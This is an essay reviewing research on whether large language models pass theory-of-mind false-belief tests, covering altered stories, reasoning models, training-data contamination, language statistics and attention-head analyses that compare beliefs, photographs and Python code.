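In a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency. He also made his own test stricter. To each original false-belief story he added three versions in which the character's belief is true, plus mirror images of all four, and a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to pass the task. These changes and other corrections to the stories cut GPT-3.5's score from 90 to 20 percent and GPT-4's from 95 to 75 percent. The new scores justified Ullman's doubts about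 GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's performance was harder to dismiss.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) found in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that GPT-4 answered 97.5 percent of the belief questions correctly for the original stories about moved objects. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, it got none right, while an older model, davinci-002, scored 67 and 71 percent. There were only a few stories of each kind, but the decline suggests that newer models relied too much on the usual plot.

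### Looking without recognising

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added a few words at a time to a story to try to find the exact step at which GPT-4 went wrong. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

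| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20 |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27 |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90 |

Explaining "transparent" didn't help, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. GPT-4 seems to have missed that someone who looks at ice cream in a clear container will know it's ice cream. Pi and colleagues conclude that modern models do more than match patterns but fail to make some common-sense inferences.

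However, the last version almost states what Anna believes, so GPT-4's 90 percent shows that it could ignore the label, but not that it could work out her belief from what was in front of her.

### Reasoning models and new stories

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested models trained to reason before they answer. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the published ones might be in the training data. For example, they replaced the bag of popcorn with a box of toys labelled "nike shoes". The table shows average scores on two questions per story, where 1 means that both the answers and the reasoning were right.

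| Alteration | Claude, thinking | Claude, not thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Character can't read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Friend reveals the contents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character wrote the label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Friend announces the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object moved between see-through containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
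| Object moved from on one container to on another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude is the only model in the test whose thinking can be turned off, so it provides the clearest evidence that reasoning helps. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it himself and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that he had put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. The example fits that conclusion, although asking "why?" may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

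The last two rows are harder to interpret. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the scene. But the stories end as Adu enters the room, not knowing what happened while he was away, and they don't mention that he looks around. Nobody needs to look for a flower that is in plain sight, so a careful reader could think the question is about what Adu expected as he walked in, which would make the models' answer correct. Scores from people on the same stories would help settle this.

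In its reasoning about the last story, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues warn that a model might use this kind of recognition as a shortcut. They don't think it explains most of the progress, because models also improved at stories about lies, jokes and double bluffs. But they can't rule it out for every test.

De Haan and colleagues reprint another team's scores on a reworded set of Sally-type stories. These scores suggest that reasoning can make this problem worse.

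| | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 49 | 73 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became nearly perfect on questions about false beliefs but no better overall, as we would expect if it increasingly assumed that the character must be wrong. A test with only false beliefs would have made it look much improved. More reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since it made o1 better at questions about true beliefs.

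Changing the question can also expose a shortcut. In *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), someone leaves a conversation to get coffee while the others discuss a dog's breed. The model then has to answer questions in several formats about who knows the breed. In the reprinted results, o1-preview answered all the questions about a given piece of information correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4o and 2 percent for o3-mini at high effort.

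### Published tests in the training data

Shapira and colleagues noticed that models did best on the oldest datasets. This may be because models had trained on them, or because researchers deliberately made the newer ones harder. Outsiders can't measure how much of a test has leaked into a closed model's training data, but OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4 trained on material from BIG-bench, a public collection that includes one of the tests Shapira and colleagues used.

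New stories prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer word for word, but it may still have seen the same plot in training. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 questions written from scratch, covering false beliefs, hints, faux pas and other social situations. The best GPT-4 version scored 75 percent across the eight tasks, compared with 85 percent for graduate students, but it beat the students on false beliefs. Chen and colleagues think this is because false-belief stories follow a strict template and many examples had already been published.

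Altered stories also become public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The forum post *a tom test popcorn or chocolate* reprints Ullman's transparent-bag story, and de Haan and colleagues published their own stories in full. A correct answer to the transparent-bag story is therefore weaker evidence that a model can infer beliefs today than it would have been in 2023.

### How much can a model learn from text?

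In February 2026, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages about moved objects. The character either sees the move or misses it. Each passage mentions both places twice, so counting words is no help. For every passage, the researchers calculated

log odds = ln(probability of the old place ÷ probability of the new place)

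If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "box", the old location, and 0.2 to "basket", the new one, the log odds of "box" over "basket" are ln 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if she saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character knew. A model can meet this criterion and still answer wrongly. If its log odds drop from 3 to 1 when the character sees the move, for example, it still picks the wrong place. The best models chose correctly 74.5 percent of the time and the average model 56.4 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Accuracy tended to rise by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

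Trott and colleagues then used each model's log odds to predict people's answers. Whichever model they used, also knowing whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions a lot, so language statistics didn't fully explain the answers. They did better at explaining a subtler effect. Both people and models chose the old place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", possibly because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are uncertain or false. The effect in people was about as large as in a typical model.

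"Language statistics" here covers everything a model learns by predicting text, which could be a memorised plot or a way of keeping track of what characters know. The study is therefore better evidence about where the human ability comes from than about whether models make inferences. It did not include the leading closed models, which might match people's answers more closely.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

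Sahin, Webb and Frankland looked inside two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 27B, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (November 2026). In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The correct answer to where Alice would go to find the truck is Elm Avenue. In a matching story, she watches Bob move it, so the answer is Juniper Lane.

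Two other tasks involve no beliefs, but each includes a record that can go out of date, as Alice's belief can. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck is in the photograph. The other is a short Python program with a list called a. If the program sets b = a.copy(), b is a separate list that stays the same when a changes. If it sets b = a, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

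The researchers studied the models' attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the point where the model writes the next one. Qwen has 1,920 of them. The researchers recorded a head's output on one prompt, then ran the model on another prompt and replaced the same head's output with the recorded one. If the model's answer shifts, that head's output affects the answer.

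To find out what kind of information a head carries, they needed carefully matched prompts. Suppose the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the first prompt and Alice sees it. In the second, it moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and she misses it. The answer to both is Elm Avenue, so transferring a head that only carries the name of the answer should make no difference. But a head that signals that Alice is up to date should push the second answer towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong for both prompts. The score for each head is

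score = (J − E after the swap) − (J − E before the swap)

where J and E are the model's raw scores, or logits, for Juniper Lane and Elm Avenue. If Elm Avenue leads by 5 before the swap and by 2 afterwards, the head scores −2 − (−5) = 3.

In Qwen, the attention heads that detected a mismatch between a belief and the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. A largely separate set of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The pattern of mismatch scores was similar for beliefs, photographs and code, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

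Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the signal transfers between tasks. They measured how the mismatch heads' outputs differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the answers by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size. The corresponding signal from belief stories shifted them by 20.9, and the one from Python by 15.6. But on Python questions, the belief signal had only 36 percent of the effect of Python's own signal, so the three tasks share part of a mechanism but not necessarily all of it.

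These results make simple memorisation unlikely, because a model that had only memorised Sally's story would probably not use the same heads for Python lists. However, the tests used only three story templates, and the researchers concede that the model might still be using a very abstract template.

### Is a mismatch detector a theory of mind?

False-belief scores may not measure social inference at all. Kim and colleagues adopt a principle from psychology that a theory-of-mind test should not be solvable by a simpler process, and checking for outdated records looks like a simpler process. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, also ask researchers to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning, as those who study animals try to do. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more to false beliefs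 than to outdated photographs, and many neuroscientists take this as evidence of machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the language models, although they don't claim that there is none.

But detecting a mismatch may be how a model infers a false belief, just as a calculator adds prices with the same circuit it uses to add distances. The model also has to work out that there is a mismatch, and this step could depend on knowledge about people even if the later heads are general. A photograph is outdated if someone took it before the truck moved, whereas Alice's belief is outdated if she was away and nobody told her. In another of Sahin and colleagues' stories, a woman dyes her hair and either avoids her friend or phones her with the news, so the model has to understand how a phone call changes the friend's belief. This seems to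 be the kind of step that GPT-4 missed with the transparent container.

The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations because it mainly traces what happens after the model has detected the mismatch. Researchers could look for earlier components that matter when a character sees or hears something but not when someone takes a photograph. If disabling them impaired answers about beliefs but not about photographs or code, the score would partly measure something social. If every component mattered equally for all three, it would be hard to call the test a measure of social inference in particular.

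Stories with more than one outdated belief would also help. Suppose Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue, Carol thinks it is on Oak Street, and it is really on Juniper Lane. When asked where one of them thinks the truck is, the model has to know whose belief the question is about, so a signal that a belief is out of date isn't enough. Sahin and colleagues propose tests of this kind because their own stories had only two possible answers.

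They also haven't tested whether the same attention heads matter in complicated stories where characters come and go, move things and pass on information. When other researchers generated such stories and searched for especially hard ones, GPT-4o got 9 percent right and Llama 3.1 70B got none right.

Inferring a hidden preference may require an entirely different mechanism from detecting a mismatch between a belief and the facts. A job candidate's wish to work from home can't be outdated in the way a belief can, because it doesn't describe a fact that could change. An employer has to infer the wish from his offers and remarks, and detecting mismatches isn't enough by itself to do that.

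### From stories to live interaction

The studies of altered stories, language statistics and attention heads all used written material, so they can't show whether a model that still answers correctly when stories are altered will do better with a live counterpart. Even in FANTOM, which uses conversations, the model only answers questions about them afterwards.

Results from Slater, Gong, Lupu and their colleagues suggest that neither doing well on ordinary story questions nor training on such stories reliably leads to better behaviour. But none of these studies measured how well the answers held up when the test was changed.

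Scores on altered stories might predict behaviour better than scores on the originals, because a model that knows only the usual plot would no longer do well. Researchers could check this by giving many models both kinds of story, then having them all bargain with the same programmed counterparts. If scores on the altered stories were no better at predicting which models got good deals, making story tests harder would do little to identify good negotiators.
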